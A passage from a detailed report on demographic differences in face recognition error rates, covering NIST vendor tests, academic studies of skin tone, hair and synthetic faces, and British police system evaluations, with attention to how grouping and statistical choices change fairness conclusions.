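The researchers then fitted a model with these factors and height. The best version kept skin lightness, head coverings, glasses and age. It dropped race, and also sex, even though men had failed twice as often as women. For a person of average age without glasses or a head covering, it predicted failure rates from 0.45% for the lightest skin to 8.03% for the darkest. With only 44 failures, a factor could have a real effect and still drop out. Race was also a crude measure, because the researchers had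 to reduce it to Black, white and other to cope with small numbers.

To find the cause, they ran three free face detectors on the other kiosk's photographs of the same people. The older OpenCV detector, the type used in System B, missed 8.4% of faces, and another old detector, Dlib, missed 4.0%. Both missed more people with darker skin. A newer neural network missed nobody. On carefully posed enrolment photographs, OpenCV missed 0.3% of faces and the other two missed none. Either better photographs or a better detector would have removed most of the problem.

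### Race, skin tone and false matches

*Issues Related to Face Recognition Accuracy Varying Based on Race* (Krishnapriya, Albiero and colleagues, 2020) compared error rates for African-American and white people using two neural networks. With the same threshold for everyone, African-Americans had the higher false match rate and white people had the higher false non-match rate, so which group is worse off depends on which error an auditor counts.

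*Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications* (2021) describes how this can happen. Similarity scores tend to be higher for African-Americans than for white people, both when two images show the same person and when they show different people. Suppose that every score is 0.02 higher. At a threshold of 0.70, African-Americans would then have the error rates that white people would have at 0.68, with more false matches and fewer false non-matches. Raising the threshold to 0.72 for African-Americans would give both groups the same error rates, so in this example the software can tell people apart equally well in both groups.

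In a test of four matching algorithms, *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race* (2019) found that accuracy across all thresholds could be worse or better for African-Americans. Average image quality also differed between the groups, but this did not account for the difference in scores.

Krishnapriya and colleagues then tested whether darker skin causes false matches. To keep race and sex fixed, they used only Black men from MORPH. They took one sample of different-person pairs with scores just above the threshold for a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, and another from the middle of the score range, too low to match at any sensible threshold. If dark skin caused false matches, it should have been more common in the first sample. Three people rated each photograph on a six-point scale based on the Fitzpatrick types, and at least two of them agreed on 93%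 to 96% of the photographs. The ratings were nearly the same in both samples, for both models.

The colours in a photograph can distort skin tone ratings. One Black man's 150 photographs mostly received automatic ratings of I to III, but after the researchers corrected the colours against the grey background, most were rated III to V. They therefore repeated the experiment with corrected photographs, six raters and an automatic measure, and again found no clear link between skin tone and false matches.

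That is reasonable evidence against skin tone as the main cause of Black men's false matches, at least in well-lit photographs. But almost no photographs had a rating of I or II, so the experiment compares medium with dark skin and provides little evidence about light skin. It also didn't include women. *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications* cites research on another collection, Janus, in which accuracy generally fell as skin got darker, although the darkest type had the second-lowest accuracy, not the lowest.

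The finding fits NIST's view that false positives come mainly from similar facial anatomy and occur even in pristine photographs. If that view is right, better lighting may narrow the gaps in photo capture and FNMR but leave most of the gap in FMR.

Age may matter too. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* reports that a 2019 test by Howard and colleagues found a higher FMR for Black men than for white men among those under 40, and the reverse among those aged 40 or over. The test had only 363 people, about 45 in each of eight groups, so this reversal needs confirmation.

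### Artificial faces that differ in one respect

Matching can only balance what researchers measure. Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, avoided selection altogether by generating faces:

1. They used an image generator to make 1,000 random faces and kept 100 that were realistic and varied.
2. They altered each one to produce six versions: a white, a Black and an East Asian woman and man. This gave 600 imaginary people.
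3. They changed one thing at a time about each person (pose, lighting, age or expression), for 10,200 images in all.
4. They formed 12,000 pairs meant to show the same person and 36,000 meant to show different people of the same race and sex.
5. Nine people judged each pair. The researchers discarded the two highest and two lowest judgments, and the average of the other five decided whether the pair counted as the same person.

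Three public models, a SphereFace and two ArcFace networks, generally made the fewest errors on white faces. The group they did worst on depended on what changed between the photographs. All three did worst on Black men when age changed, and one of the ArcFace models did much worse on Black women when pose changed. Differences between the sexes were less consistent than differences between races.

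This design comes closer than the others to showing cause, but it has limits. Changing a face's "race" in the generator changes several features at once, so the result doesn't show which of them matters. The generator also sometimes changed features it was supposed to hold fixed, and if it did so more often for Black faces, that alone would make the models look biased. The correct answers come from human judges, and people tend to recognise faces of their own group better. The researchers saw no such pattern in the judgments, but they couldn't ensure that the judges came from different parts of the world. Each group also has only 100 imaginary people, however many pairs are made from them.

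### The dispute over adjustment

Albiero and Bowyer (2020), in *Is Face Recognition Sexist?*, attributed face recognition's lower accuracy for women largely to biology and gendered hairstyles, not to recognition methods or training data. On this view, comparing women and men without matching for hairstyle can lead developers to the wrong cause and therefore the wrong remedy. For example, a developer who blamed the gap on too few women in the training data would balance the data, but experiments at Notre Dame suggest that this wouldn't close the gap.

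The argument against matching on hair is that people's hair isn't adjusted before they use a border gate. Suppose that FNMR is 1% when the face is clear and 4% when hair covers part of it, for both sexes. If hair covers part of the face in 60% of women's photographs and 10% of men's, FNMR is 2.8% for women and 1.3% for men. Matching on hair would reduce the measured gap to zero, by the same arithmetic as in Simpson's paradox, but the gate would still fail to match women more than twice as often as men.

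In that example, hair explains the whole gap but doesn't excuse it, because developers can work on the software's trouble with hair. If a new version cut FNMR for covered faces from 4% to 2%, women's rate would fall to 1.6% and men's to 1.1%, even if nobody's hair changed. Albiero and colleagues accepted part of this argument in 2021. They acknowledged that some people would consider the causes irrelevant, and they argued that the field should seek more equal accuracy either way.

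Much of the disagreement comes from using one comparison to answer another's question:

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| People as they arrive | Which group fails more often in this use? |
| Photographs matched on hair | Would women still fail more often if hair covered their faces and men's equally? |
| Model with several factors | Which measured factors best predict failure when the others are equal? |
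| Skin tone among Black men only | Do Black men with darker skin have more false matches than other Black men? |
| Artificial faces | Do errors change when only the generated race or sex changes? |

An agency deciding whether to deploy a system needs the first comparison, made with people like its own users. Nextgov's *TSA's facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025) reports that in a US government review of airport systems, matching succeeded for 98% of Black volunteers, the lowest rate of any group, and for more than 99% of people overall. Black travellers face that lower rate whatever its cause. Once a gap appears, the other comparisons help identify which part of the system to fix, as they did with System B's detector.

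Adjusting for a factor is easiest to defend when people can change it with little difficulty. Cook and colleagues noted in 2025 that an operator can ask people to take off their glasses, but nobody can change their skin or age. Head coverings are harder to classify because a traveller who wears one for religious reasons may not be free to remove it. At System B, 19 of the 79 volunteers who wore a head covering failed.

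## United States government tests on millions of images

University researchers usually test face recognition on a few hundred or a few thousand people. NIST can use photographs that US government agencies collect in their daily work, so it can test on millions. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from four collections:

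| Collection | Photo quality | Labels besides sex and age |
|---|---|---|
| US police mugshots | High | Race |
| Applications for immigration benefits | High | Country of birth |
| Visa applications | High | Country of birth |
| Travellers entering the US | Lower | Country of birth |

Only the mugshots came with race labels, so for the other collections the researchers used country of birth in place of race. They restricted this analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration, because someone born in Ghana, for example, is more likely than someone born in France to have ancestors from the same part of the world. They grouped the countries into seven regions.

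False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. For most algorithms, women's false match rate was two to five times men's. Grother and colleagues chose not to average results across algorithms. An agency normally uses only one algorithm, and its results may differ from the average.

### How much countries in one region differ

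To compare countries, Grother and colleagues matched 442,019 application photographs against 441,517 photographs of other people. This gave 195 billion pairs of photographs of different people, drawn from NIST's 696,288 subjects. They set each algorithm's threshold to give a false match rate of 0.00003 on mugshots, or 30 false matches per million comparisons.

The researchers published maps of the FMR within and between countries. The table below uses their map for an algorithm from Imperial College London and covers men aged 35 to 50. The last column gives the average FMR for all comparisons within a region, including those between countries, as if each country had supplied the same number of photographs.

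| Region | Lowest country (false matches per million) | Highest country | Whole region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Europe | Russia, 21 | Ukraine, 36 | 26 |
| South Asia | Iran, 140 | India, 260 | 88 |
| Caribbean | Jamaica, 120 | Haiti, 230 | 150 |
| Central America | Nicaragua, 230 | Mexico, 710 | 340 |
| West Africa | Liberia, 440 | Ghana, 620 | 420 |
| East Asia | Thailand, 720 | Vietnam, 1,500 | 500 |
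| East Africa | Kenya, 400 | Somalia, 6,800 | 1,300 |

East Africa had by far the highest rate, mainly because of Somalia, whose men had 17 times the FMR of Kenyan men. Kenyan men had a lower rate than men from Ghana, Liberia or Nigeria, even though East Africa's rate was three times West Africa's. If Kenya had been the only East African country in the test, the region would have ranked third, behind East Asia and West Africa. Similarly, Mexican men had a higher rate than men from any of the three West African countries, even though Central America's rate was lower than West Africa's.

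In West Africa, South Asia and East Asia, each region's rate is lower than the rate of any country in it. Pairs of men from different countries lower the regional average, most of all in South Asia, where NIST grouped India and Pakistan with Iran and Iraq. The algorithm falsely matched Indian men with Iraqi men only about 16 times per million comparisons. If the region included only India and Pakistan, its rate would be about 170 instead of 88, above the Caribbean's rather than below it.

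The differences were even larger among women of the same age. The algorithm falsely matched about 1 in 20 pairs of Somali women, compared with about 1 in 13,000 pairs of Polish women. Most of the Somali women wore head coverings that left only the face visible, which may have raised their false match rate. But Somali men almost never wore them and also had the highest false match rate among men, so head coverings can't be the whole explanation.

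### Findings that changed with the collection

In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest FMR. Black and Asian people also had elevated rates, but which of the two groups had the higher rate depended on sex and on the algorithm. In the application photographs, people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia had the highest rates. None of the 24 countries could serve as a proxy for American Indians, so the group with the highest FMR in the mugshots was missing from the application photograph results.

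The FNMR results for Black people reversed between the mugshots and the border photographs. In the mugshots, Black people had the lowest FNMR, and Asian people and American Indians had higher rates than white people. In the border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others, especially if they were older.

Different labels alone don't explain this reversal. Grother and colleagues attributed it to image quality. Police take mugshots with equipment and lighting meant to work for both dark and light skin, while border photographs often fall short of the standard. They also warned that the mugshot result might reflect how much time had passed between each person's photographs. Still, someone who read only the mugshot results would get the wrong idea of who fails to match at the border.

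Grouping people by race alone can also hide a difference between the sexes. The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade group, quoted one algorithm's FMR on mugshots as 0.025% for Black men and 0.1% for Black women, or 2.5 and 10 times the rate for white men. Pooling equal numbers of male-male and female-female pairs would give Black people an FMR of 0.0625%, about six times the rate for white men. This pooled figure is too high for Black men and too low for Black women.

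The association stressed that all these rates were at or below 0.1%, and that only 4 of 116 algorithms exceeded 1% for any group in the mugshots. Such rates are reassuring for a single comparison but less so for a database search. If comparisons were independent, a Black woman searched against 1,000 other Black women at an FMR of 0.1% would have about a 63% chance of at least one false match. A white man searched against 1,000 other white men would have about a 10% chance. An operator would normally use a stricter threshold for searches, but using the same threshold for everyone could still leave a large difference between groups.

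### Algorithms developed in Asia

Most algorithms had a high FMR on East Asian faces, but several from Chinese developers, including Megvii, Dahua and Yitu, did not. NIST suggested that more diverse training data might explain this, but noted that the study hadn't examined causes. Yitu said in 2017 that its training data included about a billion photographs of Chinese nationals.

A developer's location alone doesn't determine which groups have a high FMR. SenseTime and Deepglint, which are also Chinese, had the usual high FMR across East Asia. Two developers that NIST understood to be from South Asia showed no similar advantage on South Asian faces. In a later talk, NIST reported that some Chinese algorithms had a higher FMR in Europe.

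The label "East Asian" also hides how narrow the exception can be. This table compares Yitu's algorithm with Imperial's, again for men aged 35 to 50:

| Country | Imperial (false matches per million) | Yitu |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1,000 | 30 |
| Japan | 890 | 140 |
| Korea | 1,100 | 100 |
| Philippines | 1,300 | 300 |
| Thailand | 720 | 81 |
| Vietnam | 1,500 | 110 |
| Poland, for comparison | 34 | 32 |

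With Yitu's algorithm, Chinese men had about the same false match rate as Polish men, but Filipino men had nine times the Polish rate. Averaging the six East Asian countries equally gives a rate of 43 per million, less than twice Eastern Europe's 23. A regional comparison would therefore make the algorithm look almost unbiased and hide its higher rate for Filipino men.

The choice of countries changes which of the two algorithms looks fairer. Across all 24 countries, Yitu's looks fairer because its highest rate is about 135 times its lowest, compared with about 316 times for Imperial's. Across the six East Asian countries, Imperial's looks fairer, with a ratio of 2 compared with 10 for Yitu's. But a Filipino man would still be better off with Yitu's, because its rate for Filipino men is less than half of Imperial's lowest East Asian rate.

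### The current table and its 50 cells

NIST now tests new algorithms as developers submit them and publishes summary measures for each one. It described these measures in a 2022 report, *Summarizing Demographic Differentials*. For FMR, NIST divides people into five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes, which makes 50 cells. Both people in a pair come from the same cell. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall FMR of 0.00003.

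The table's main ratios summarise the cells in different ways:

| Ratio | How it is calculated |
|---|---|
| Worst to best | The highest of the 50 cells divided by the lowest |
| Women to men | Average of 25 cells divided by the average of the other 25 |
| A region to Eastern Europe | Average of 10 cells divided by the average of 10 |
| Over 65 to ages 20 to 35 | Average of 10 cells divided by the average of 10 |

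The averages are geometric means, which NIST finds by multiplying 25 rates together and taking the 25th root. This keeps one very high rate from dominating the result, as it would in an ordinary average. The ratio of women's to men's geometric means is also the geometric mean of the 25 separate ratios between women and men of the same region and age.

Each demographic group counts equally, however many of a system's real users belong to it. When NIST tested searches with a Canon algorithm, women's false positive identification rate (FPIR) was about 3 times men's at ages 12 to 15, 9 times at ages 30 to 45 and 21 times above 60. Counting all seven age bands in that test equally gives a ratio of about 7.5, which would overstate the difference at a school and understate it at a pension office.

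Because of the averaging, the sex, region and age ratios can also never be larger than the worst-to-best ratio, and they are often much smaller. Verihubs, a vendor of identity checks, quotes an extreme case from the 2022 report. At a threshold that gave Polish men aged 35 to 50 an FMR of 1 in 25,000, Nigerian women aged 65 and over had an FMR of about 1 in 35, roughly 700 times as high. Comparing women with men, or Nigerians with Poles, would not isolate that group.

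The choice of groups can affect a product's reputation. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reports that Corsight AI announced its algorithm had an equal FMR for men and women across Black and white test groups. In NIST's July 2022 results, Corsight's worst group had an FMR 20.63 times the geometric mean of all groups. Both results can be true because NIST also separates people by age and by more regions. Corsight's result wasn't unusually bad, since this measure ranged from about 6 to over 300 across algorithms.

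NIST breaks FNMR down only by region of birth, so the table can't show whether women or older people fail to match more often. The FNMR results also come from different photographs and a stricter threshold, which gives an overall FMR of 0.00001. A buyer therefore can't combine an algorithm's FMR and FNMR to describe how it would perform at one setting.

Biometric Update reported that the worst region's FNMR was almost always between one and two times the geometric mean. The coarser groups could explain part of the contrast with FMR, but the 2019 report also found much smaller differences in FNMR than in FMR, so the grouping is unlikely to be the main reason.

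Two algorithms could easily rank in a different order from one column to another. Suppose that one algorithm's FMR for women is 1.5 times its FMR for men in every cell. Another's is the same for both sexes in four age groups, but 32 times as high for women in the oldest. The table would give ratios of 1.5 and 2, so the first algorithm would look fairer, though the second would be fairer for users under 65. NIST's notes define the columns without comparing named algorithms, so they don't identify a real pair whose order changes between the sex, region and worst-to-best ratios. The comparison of Yitu with Imperial shows that such reversals happen in NIST's data.

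### Results in 2026

Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reported in September that the leading algorithms had changed but the differences between groups remained. In a June 2026 talk, *Face Recognition: A Solved Problem?*, Patrick Grother showed a country map for a newer algorithm from Innovatrics. Among men aged 20 to 35, its FMR was about 1 in 24,000 for Poland, 1 in 1,600 for Vietnam and 1 in 1,550 for Ghana.

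Grother labelled north-east and south-east Asia separately on this map, and the split changes how East Asia compares with Central America. These rates again count each country equally and include comparisons between countries in the same group:

| Group | False matches per million |
|---|---|
| Central America | 195 |
| East Asia, all six countries | 160 |
| China, Japan and Korea | 186 |
| Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam | 320 |

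When East Asia is treated as one group, its men have a lower FMR than Central American men. When it is split in two, men from the three south-eastern countries have a rate well above Central America's. Both parts of East Asia also have a higher rate than the whole, again because the whole includes mixed pairs, with one man from each part, which lower its rate. The current table's 50 cells have the same weakness, since the people in a pair need only come from the same region. East Asia can therefore have a low rate in that table even if every East Asian country has a higher one.

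Grother's map also leaves out Somalia and Ethiopia, so Kenya is the only East African country on it. Kenya's rate is about 1 in 2,700, lower than Ghana's or Vietnam's. Much of the large apparent improvement for East Africans since the 2019 maps could come from leaving out those two countries rather than from better algorithms.

NIST's tests don't always define regions the same way. In its test of database searches, NIST defines East Asia as China, Japan, Korea and Taiwan, which leaves out the three south-eastern countries. South Asia includes Afghanistan, Bangladesh, Myanmar and Nepal, but not Iran or Iraq. The 2019 search test used mugshots with race labels, and false positive rates were notably high for Black women. The current search test has no category for Black women as such, only one for women born in West Africa.

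Search results also depend on who is in the database. According to NIST's guide, updated in December 2025, the FPIR is about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women. The database holds 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, but only 0.4 times as many West African women. Dividing the FPIR ratios by these population ratios gives roughly 60 and 50 per enrolled woman. This assumes that searches work by separate comparisons, that false matches are fairly rare and come mostly from within the same group, and that each woman has a similar number of photographs.

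So most of the apparent difference between East Asian and West African women may come from the database. NIST warns that its FPIR figures don't carry over to other databases. NIST also found an algorithm whose FPIR for every group was at most three times its FPIR for Eastern European women, so large differences aren't inevitable.

### What large samples settle

With so many photographs, chance is unlikely to explain the largest differences. Grother and colleagues checked the high FMR for Somali men, which was based on 1.7 million comparisons among 2,632 images of 1,974 men. False matches from men mislabelled under two identities were an unlikely explanation, because the rate was also high between Somali and Ethiopian men, and the same man was unlikely to appear under both nationalities. Average similarity scores were also high, so a few unusual pairs weren't responsible for the high rate.

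Even with millions of images, dividing people into too many demographic groups can leave too few false matches in each to measure its rate reliably. If the 442,019 application photographs were spread evenly over 24 countries, five age groups and two sexes, each of the 240 combinations would have about 1,800 photographs. Comparing these with a similar number of other photographs gives about 3.4 million pairs and, at an FMR of 0.00003, about 100 false matches. A combination with a tenth as many photographs would have only about one. If the same photographs were divided into 50 combinations, each would have more than 2,000 false matches on average. This is a good reason to merge countries, even though merging hides differences between them.

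The researchers found differences in false non-match rate (FNMR) between groups difficult to measure on high-quality application photographs, even with this much data, because the algorithms failed to match so few people.

A large sample doesn't correct a badly chosen threshold either. It only lets researchers measure the misleading error rates more precisely. Three algorithms, including one from SenseTime, had high false match rates for almost every pair of countries because the researchers set the thresholds on mugshots and then applied them to application photographs.

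NIST uses Nigeria to illustrate the limits of country of birth as a demographic category, since Nigerians include Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and many smaller ethnic groups. More photographs of Nigerians would make the national error rate more precise, but NIST has no ethnicity records, so it cannot check whether the software works equally well for each group.

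## Tests of British police systems with 401 volunteers

According to POST, Parliament's science and technology research office, British police forces mainly use face recognition software from NEC, Cognitec and Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory has tested a product from each of these companies and one from Corsight on the same 401 volunteers. Unlike NIST's tests, which cover millions of people, these tests have as few as 45 people in a group, so one person's result can change which group appears worst off.

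Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, describes how the laboratory built the test set. Most of the volunteers came from agencies for actors and extras, and police cadets made up the under-18s. In July and August 2022, staff photographed them indoors and outdoors and asked for selfies. The volunteers also walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff, about ten times each, during real deployments of live recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. The groups were:

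| Ethnicity | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53 | 45 |
| Black | 60 | 51 |
| White | 82 | 86 |
| Mixed and other | 8 | 16 |

"Asian" here covers people of Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi and Chinese background, so it isn't comparable with NIST's East Asian group. Mansfield reports 405 volunteers, though the groups listed there add up to 403.

The Metropolitan Police supplied about 180,000 custody photographs of about 116,000 people to stand in for a police database. There were roughly 30,000 photographs for each sex within each of the three main ethnicities. The laboratory calculates an error rate for each volunteer and averages these rates within each group, so each volunteer has equal weight regardless of how many photographs there are of them.

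In its 2023 and 2025 reports, the laboratory considered a system equitable if it met any one of three criteria:

- Performance doesn't vary between groups, for example because the software makes no false matches at the chosen threshold.
- The variation is not statistically significant at the 5% level.
- The variation makes no practical difference to the people affected.

The criterion based on statistical significance is easier to meet in a small test. In its 2026 report on Corsight, the laboratory instead assessed whether any significant variation mattered in practice, but a difference that wasn't significant still passed.

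### False positives on the Police National Database

Police use Cognitec's software to search the Police National Database for people in photographs from security cameras, phones and social media. The laboratory measured these false positive identification rates (FPIR), in per cent, at four thresholds:

| Group | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 0.4 | 3.8 | 18.7 | 41.7 |
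| All men | 0.1 | 1.5 | 7.3 | 23.2 |
| Asian | 0.2 | 4.0 | 18.6 | 43.7 |
| Black | 0.6 | 5.5 | 23.7 | 51.0 |
| White | 0.0 | 0.04 | 2.4 | 11.6 |
| Asian women | 0.0 | 3.0 | 20.9 | 48.0 |
| Asian men | 0.4 | 5.3 | 15.8 | 38.6 |
| Black women | 1.2 | 9.9 | 38.5 | 71.6 |
| Black men | 0.0 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 26.8 |
| White women | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 14.9 |
| White men | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 8.4 |

At a threshold of 0.80, Black people have the highest FPIR of the three ethnicities, but their 5.5% is an average of 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. Black women have the highest rate among women, followed by Asian and then White women, but Asian men have the highest rate among men, and Black men are close to White men. Women have a higher rate than men overall and among Black and White people, but a lower one among Asian people.

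Chance is a poor explanation for the difference between Black women and Black men. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the true rates were equal, is below 0.001. The difference between Asian men and Asian women has a p-value of 0.339, so chance could easily explain it. The order of these two Asian groups also flips back at 0.75.

The laboratory didn't compare Asian men with Black men. The difference of 4.9 percentage points is about 2.2 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.03. That is weak evidence for a comparison picked after seeing the results. The Asian men's rate is also what would result if two or three of the 45 men had a false positive on every search. Asian men have the higher rate at all four thresholds, but those results come from the same men and so aren't independent.

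The White false positive rate at 0.80 is 0.04%, with a standard error of 0.04%. The standard error of a group's average equals the average itself when only one person in the group has any errors, so all the White false positives came from one person out of 168.

FPIR also varied with age. At 0.80, it was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those aged 42 to 76 (p = 0.005 across the four age bands). The oldest band spans 35 years, so someone in it has fewer people of a similar age in the database to be confused with. This could explain the lower rate even if the software is no better at telling older faces apart.

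### Whose photographs the software wrongly returns

Because a false positive can make a suspect of the person whose custody photograph the software returns, the laboratory also counted who the wrong candidates were. At a threshold of 0.70, the top candidates in searches for absent people were divided as follows, in per cent:

| Mix of people searched for | Asian women | Asian men | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
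|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six equal groups | 20 | 19 | 37 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Census population | 17 | 15 | 15 | 5 | 33 | 16 |
| People arrested | 4 | 27 | 9 | 16 | 14 | 29 |

The group most often wrongly returned is Black women in the first row, White women in the second and White men in the third, although the software, threshold and groups are the same in all three. The laboratory concluded that the mix of searches can affect equitability more than bias in the algorithm does.

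Each group's share of the wrong candidates depends partly on how many searches it accounts for. White men account for 69% of the arrests in the third row and 29% of the wrong candidates, Asian men for 7% and 27%, and Black women for 1% and 9%. A police force could accurately report that White men were the group most often wrongly returned, even though searches for other groups were much more likely to produce a wrong candidate. The calculation also uses the test's balanced database, and a real custody database wouldn't have the same balance.

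### A replacement that made no errors

The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, chose Idemia's software for a new national matching service. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same photographs as the Cognitec test. Every correct match scored at least 3,981, and no wrong candidate scored above 3,051. At a threshold between those scores, such as 3,500, the software found everyone who was present and returned no candidates for people who were absent. The results were perfect for every group, so the laboratory judged the software equitable.

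Idemia's software was clearly better than Cognitec's on these photographs, and the wide gap between the two sets of scores is more reassuring than the absence of errors alone. But even though it made no errors on the 45 Asian men tested, it could still make errors for up to about 6% of Asian men in general. Staff usually retook blurred photographs, and each volunteer's photographs were taken at most a day or two apart, whereas police often have worse images and a custody photograph may be years old.

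The laboratory moved the threshold outside the perfect range to look for differences. At a threshold of 2,010, FPIR was 5.0% overall, 5.7% for women and 4.2% for men. But men had the higher rate among Asian people (6.7% against 5.9%) and White people (3.8% against 3.2%). Women's overall rate was higher because the rate for Black women was 9.1%, compared with 3.6% for Black men. At a threshold of 2,343, FPIR was 1.0% overall, and the rate for women (0.9%) was slightly lower than the rate for men (1.0%).

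None of these differences by sex or ethnicity was significant. But as in Cognitec's results, Black women have the highest rate among women and Asian men the highest among men. This agreement supports the pattern less than a second test on new people would, because one unusual volunteer can affect the results for every product.

### Missed matches in four products

Which sex the software misses more often depends on both the product and the ethnicity. This table gives the true positive identification rate (TPIR), in per cent, for women and then men:

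| Group | NEC, threshold 0.60 | Cognitec, 0.90 | Idemia, 7,727 | Corsight, 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 87 / 90 | 92.9 / 90.8 | 93.6 / 96.4 | 88.4 / 90.3 |
| Asian | 91 / 90 | 96.9 / 99.0 | 96.7 / 98.3 | 89.2 / 92.4 |
| Black | 83 / 90 | 90.1 / 83.0 | 90.2 / 95.3 | 87.8 / 94.3 |
| White | 89 / 88 | 92.1 / 90.5 | 94.3 / 96.0 | 88.8 / 86.5 |

NEC's and Corsight's figures come from the street video, and Cognitec's and Idemia's come from photographs. The laboratory chose strict thresholds for Cognitec and Idemia to make differences visible, so the columns don't show which product is more accurate.

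Idemia's software is the only one for which the same sex has the higher TPIR in every row. With NEC's, women have a lower TPIR than men overall, but a slightly higher one among Asian people and among White people. With Corsight's, women have a lower TPIR overall and a higher one among White people. That 2.3-point difference among White people is smaller than its standard error of about 3 points, so it is not evidence of a real advantage for White women.

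Cognitec's software missed Black men more often than Black women, while Idemia's missed Black women more often on the same photographs. Both differences are close to the 5% significance threshold (p = 0.051 and p = 0.04). With Cognitec's software, the most affected group also depended on the type of error. At a match threshold of 0.90, Black men were the most likely to be missed, and there were no false positives. At 0.80, Black women had the most false positives, and almost nobody of either sex was missed.

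### Five false alerts from one woman

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested live recognition by replaying the street video against a watchlist of the 180,000 custody photographs. At a threshold of 55, which some forces have used, the software produced seven false alerts in about 4,000 walks. The alerts involved three people, a Black woman, a Black man and an Asian man.

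A group's rate is the average of its members' personal rates, so multiplying it by the number of people gives the total of those rates. Only one person in each of these groups had an alert, so the total is that person's own rate:

| Group | FPIR | People | Personal rate of the one person | Alerts in ten walks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 0.83% | 60 | 50% | 5 |
| Black men | 0.20% | 51 | 10% | 1 |
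| Asian men | 0.22% | 45 | 10% | 1 |

The woman therefore accounts for five of the seven false alerts. Without her, Black women's FPIR would fall from the highest of the six groups to zero. The FPIR for women as a whole would fall from 0.25% to zero, below the men's 0.10%.

Her results should still be counted, because some people's faces resemble many others and a camera in a busy street will record some of them. In the NEC test, one volunteer's photographs scored above 0.6 against five different strangers, and Mansfield could find no specific reason. But one such person in a group of 60 is too few to show whether such people are more common among Black women than among other people.

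The number of people with false alerts rises from three at a threshold of 55 to 10 at 50 and 27 at 45. At 40, FPIR is 10.24% for Black women, 4.34% for Asian women, 3.14% for Black men, 2.00% for Asian men and below 0.4% for White women and men. The differences by sex, ethnicity and age are all significant. Since the same software produced both sets of results, the differences at 55 were probably not significant because there were too few alerts to compare, not because the software treated groups equally. The laboratory acknowledged that there were too few alerts at 55 to reveal variation, but it still called the software equitable at that threshold under its criteria.

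Among Asian people, the sex with the higher rate also changes with the threshold, much as it did with Cognitec's software. At a threshold of 50, the rate is 0.44% for men and zero for women, but at 40 the women's rate is more than double the men's.

### How the same data pass one test and fail another

At a threshold of 40, Corsight's TPIR was 97.4% for Black people, 95.6% for Asian people and 94.2% for White people, a significant difference (p = 0.043). When the laboratory divided the same people into six groups by ethnicity and sex, the gap grew from 3.2 to 4.5 points, but the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.18).

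This happened because the statistical test adjusts for the number of groups. For three or more groups, the laboratory used analysis of variance, which compares the variation between groups with the variation among people within them. Before the comparison, the between-group variation is divided by the number of groups minus one. Splitting by sex raised this divisor from two to five, but the published averages and standard errors imply that the between-group variation increased by only about a fifth. The test statistic therefore fell from about 3.2 to 1.5. For statistical significance, it needed to be about 3.0 with three groups and 2.2 with six.

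The choice of statistical test could also have changed whether a difference was reported as significant. In the Cognitec report, the laboratory compared women with men within each ethnicity, but in the Corsight report it tested all six groups together. At a threshold of 55, the six-group test showed no significant difference in TPIR (p = 0.15). Comparing Black women (87.8%) with Black men (94.3%) in the same Corsight results, using the Cognitec report's approach, would give a significant difference, with a p-value of about 0.03.

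That difference would not be significant after a correction for making the comparison in all three ethnicities. The laboratory ran eight tests at a threshold of 40, four on TPIR and four on FPIR. A simple correction divides the 5% significance level by eight, which gives about 0.6%. The TPIR difference by ethnicity, with a p-value of 4.3%, is then no longer significant, so the results for three groups and six no longer contradict each other. All four FPIR results remain significant.

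The laboratory considered corrections for multiple comparisons beyond the scope of the Corsight report and unnecessary for Cognitec and Idemia. Correcting Cognitec's FPIR results at 0.80 for the six main comparisons would make the overall difference between women and men (p = 0.025) statistically insignificant. The differences by ethnicity, by age and between Black women and Black men would remain significant.

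The NEC result shows the opposite risk, that a small test can miss a real difference. Black women's TPIR was 83%, against 90% for everyone else, but the p-value of 0.051 was just too high to count as significant. Mansfield therefore judged TPIR equitable by sex and ethnicity. But the standard error of the difference was about 3.5 points, so a test this size would miss a true difference of seven points about half the time.

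The findings on age changed just as easily with Idemia. The oldest group had a significantly higher TPIR at thresholds of 6,040 and 6,660, but not at 7,727 (p = 0.092). When the laboratory used only phone photographs like those officers take, the difference at 7,727 was significant (p = 0.046).

In the street tests, the groups also walked past the cameras on different days. Corsight's TPIR ranged from 84.2% on one day at Oxford Street to 93.3% at Piccadilly Circus, where more of the Black volunteers took part. Some of Black volunteers' apparent advantage over White volunteers therefore comes from the setting. In the NEC test, volunteers under 21 had a significantly lower TPIR than older ones, but most of the youngest were cadets who attended on the most crowded day. On that day, the software recognised 77% of people shorter than 170 centimetres and 91% of taller people, probably because the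 crowd hid shorter people from the camera.

### Watchlists that change the verdict

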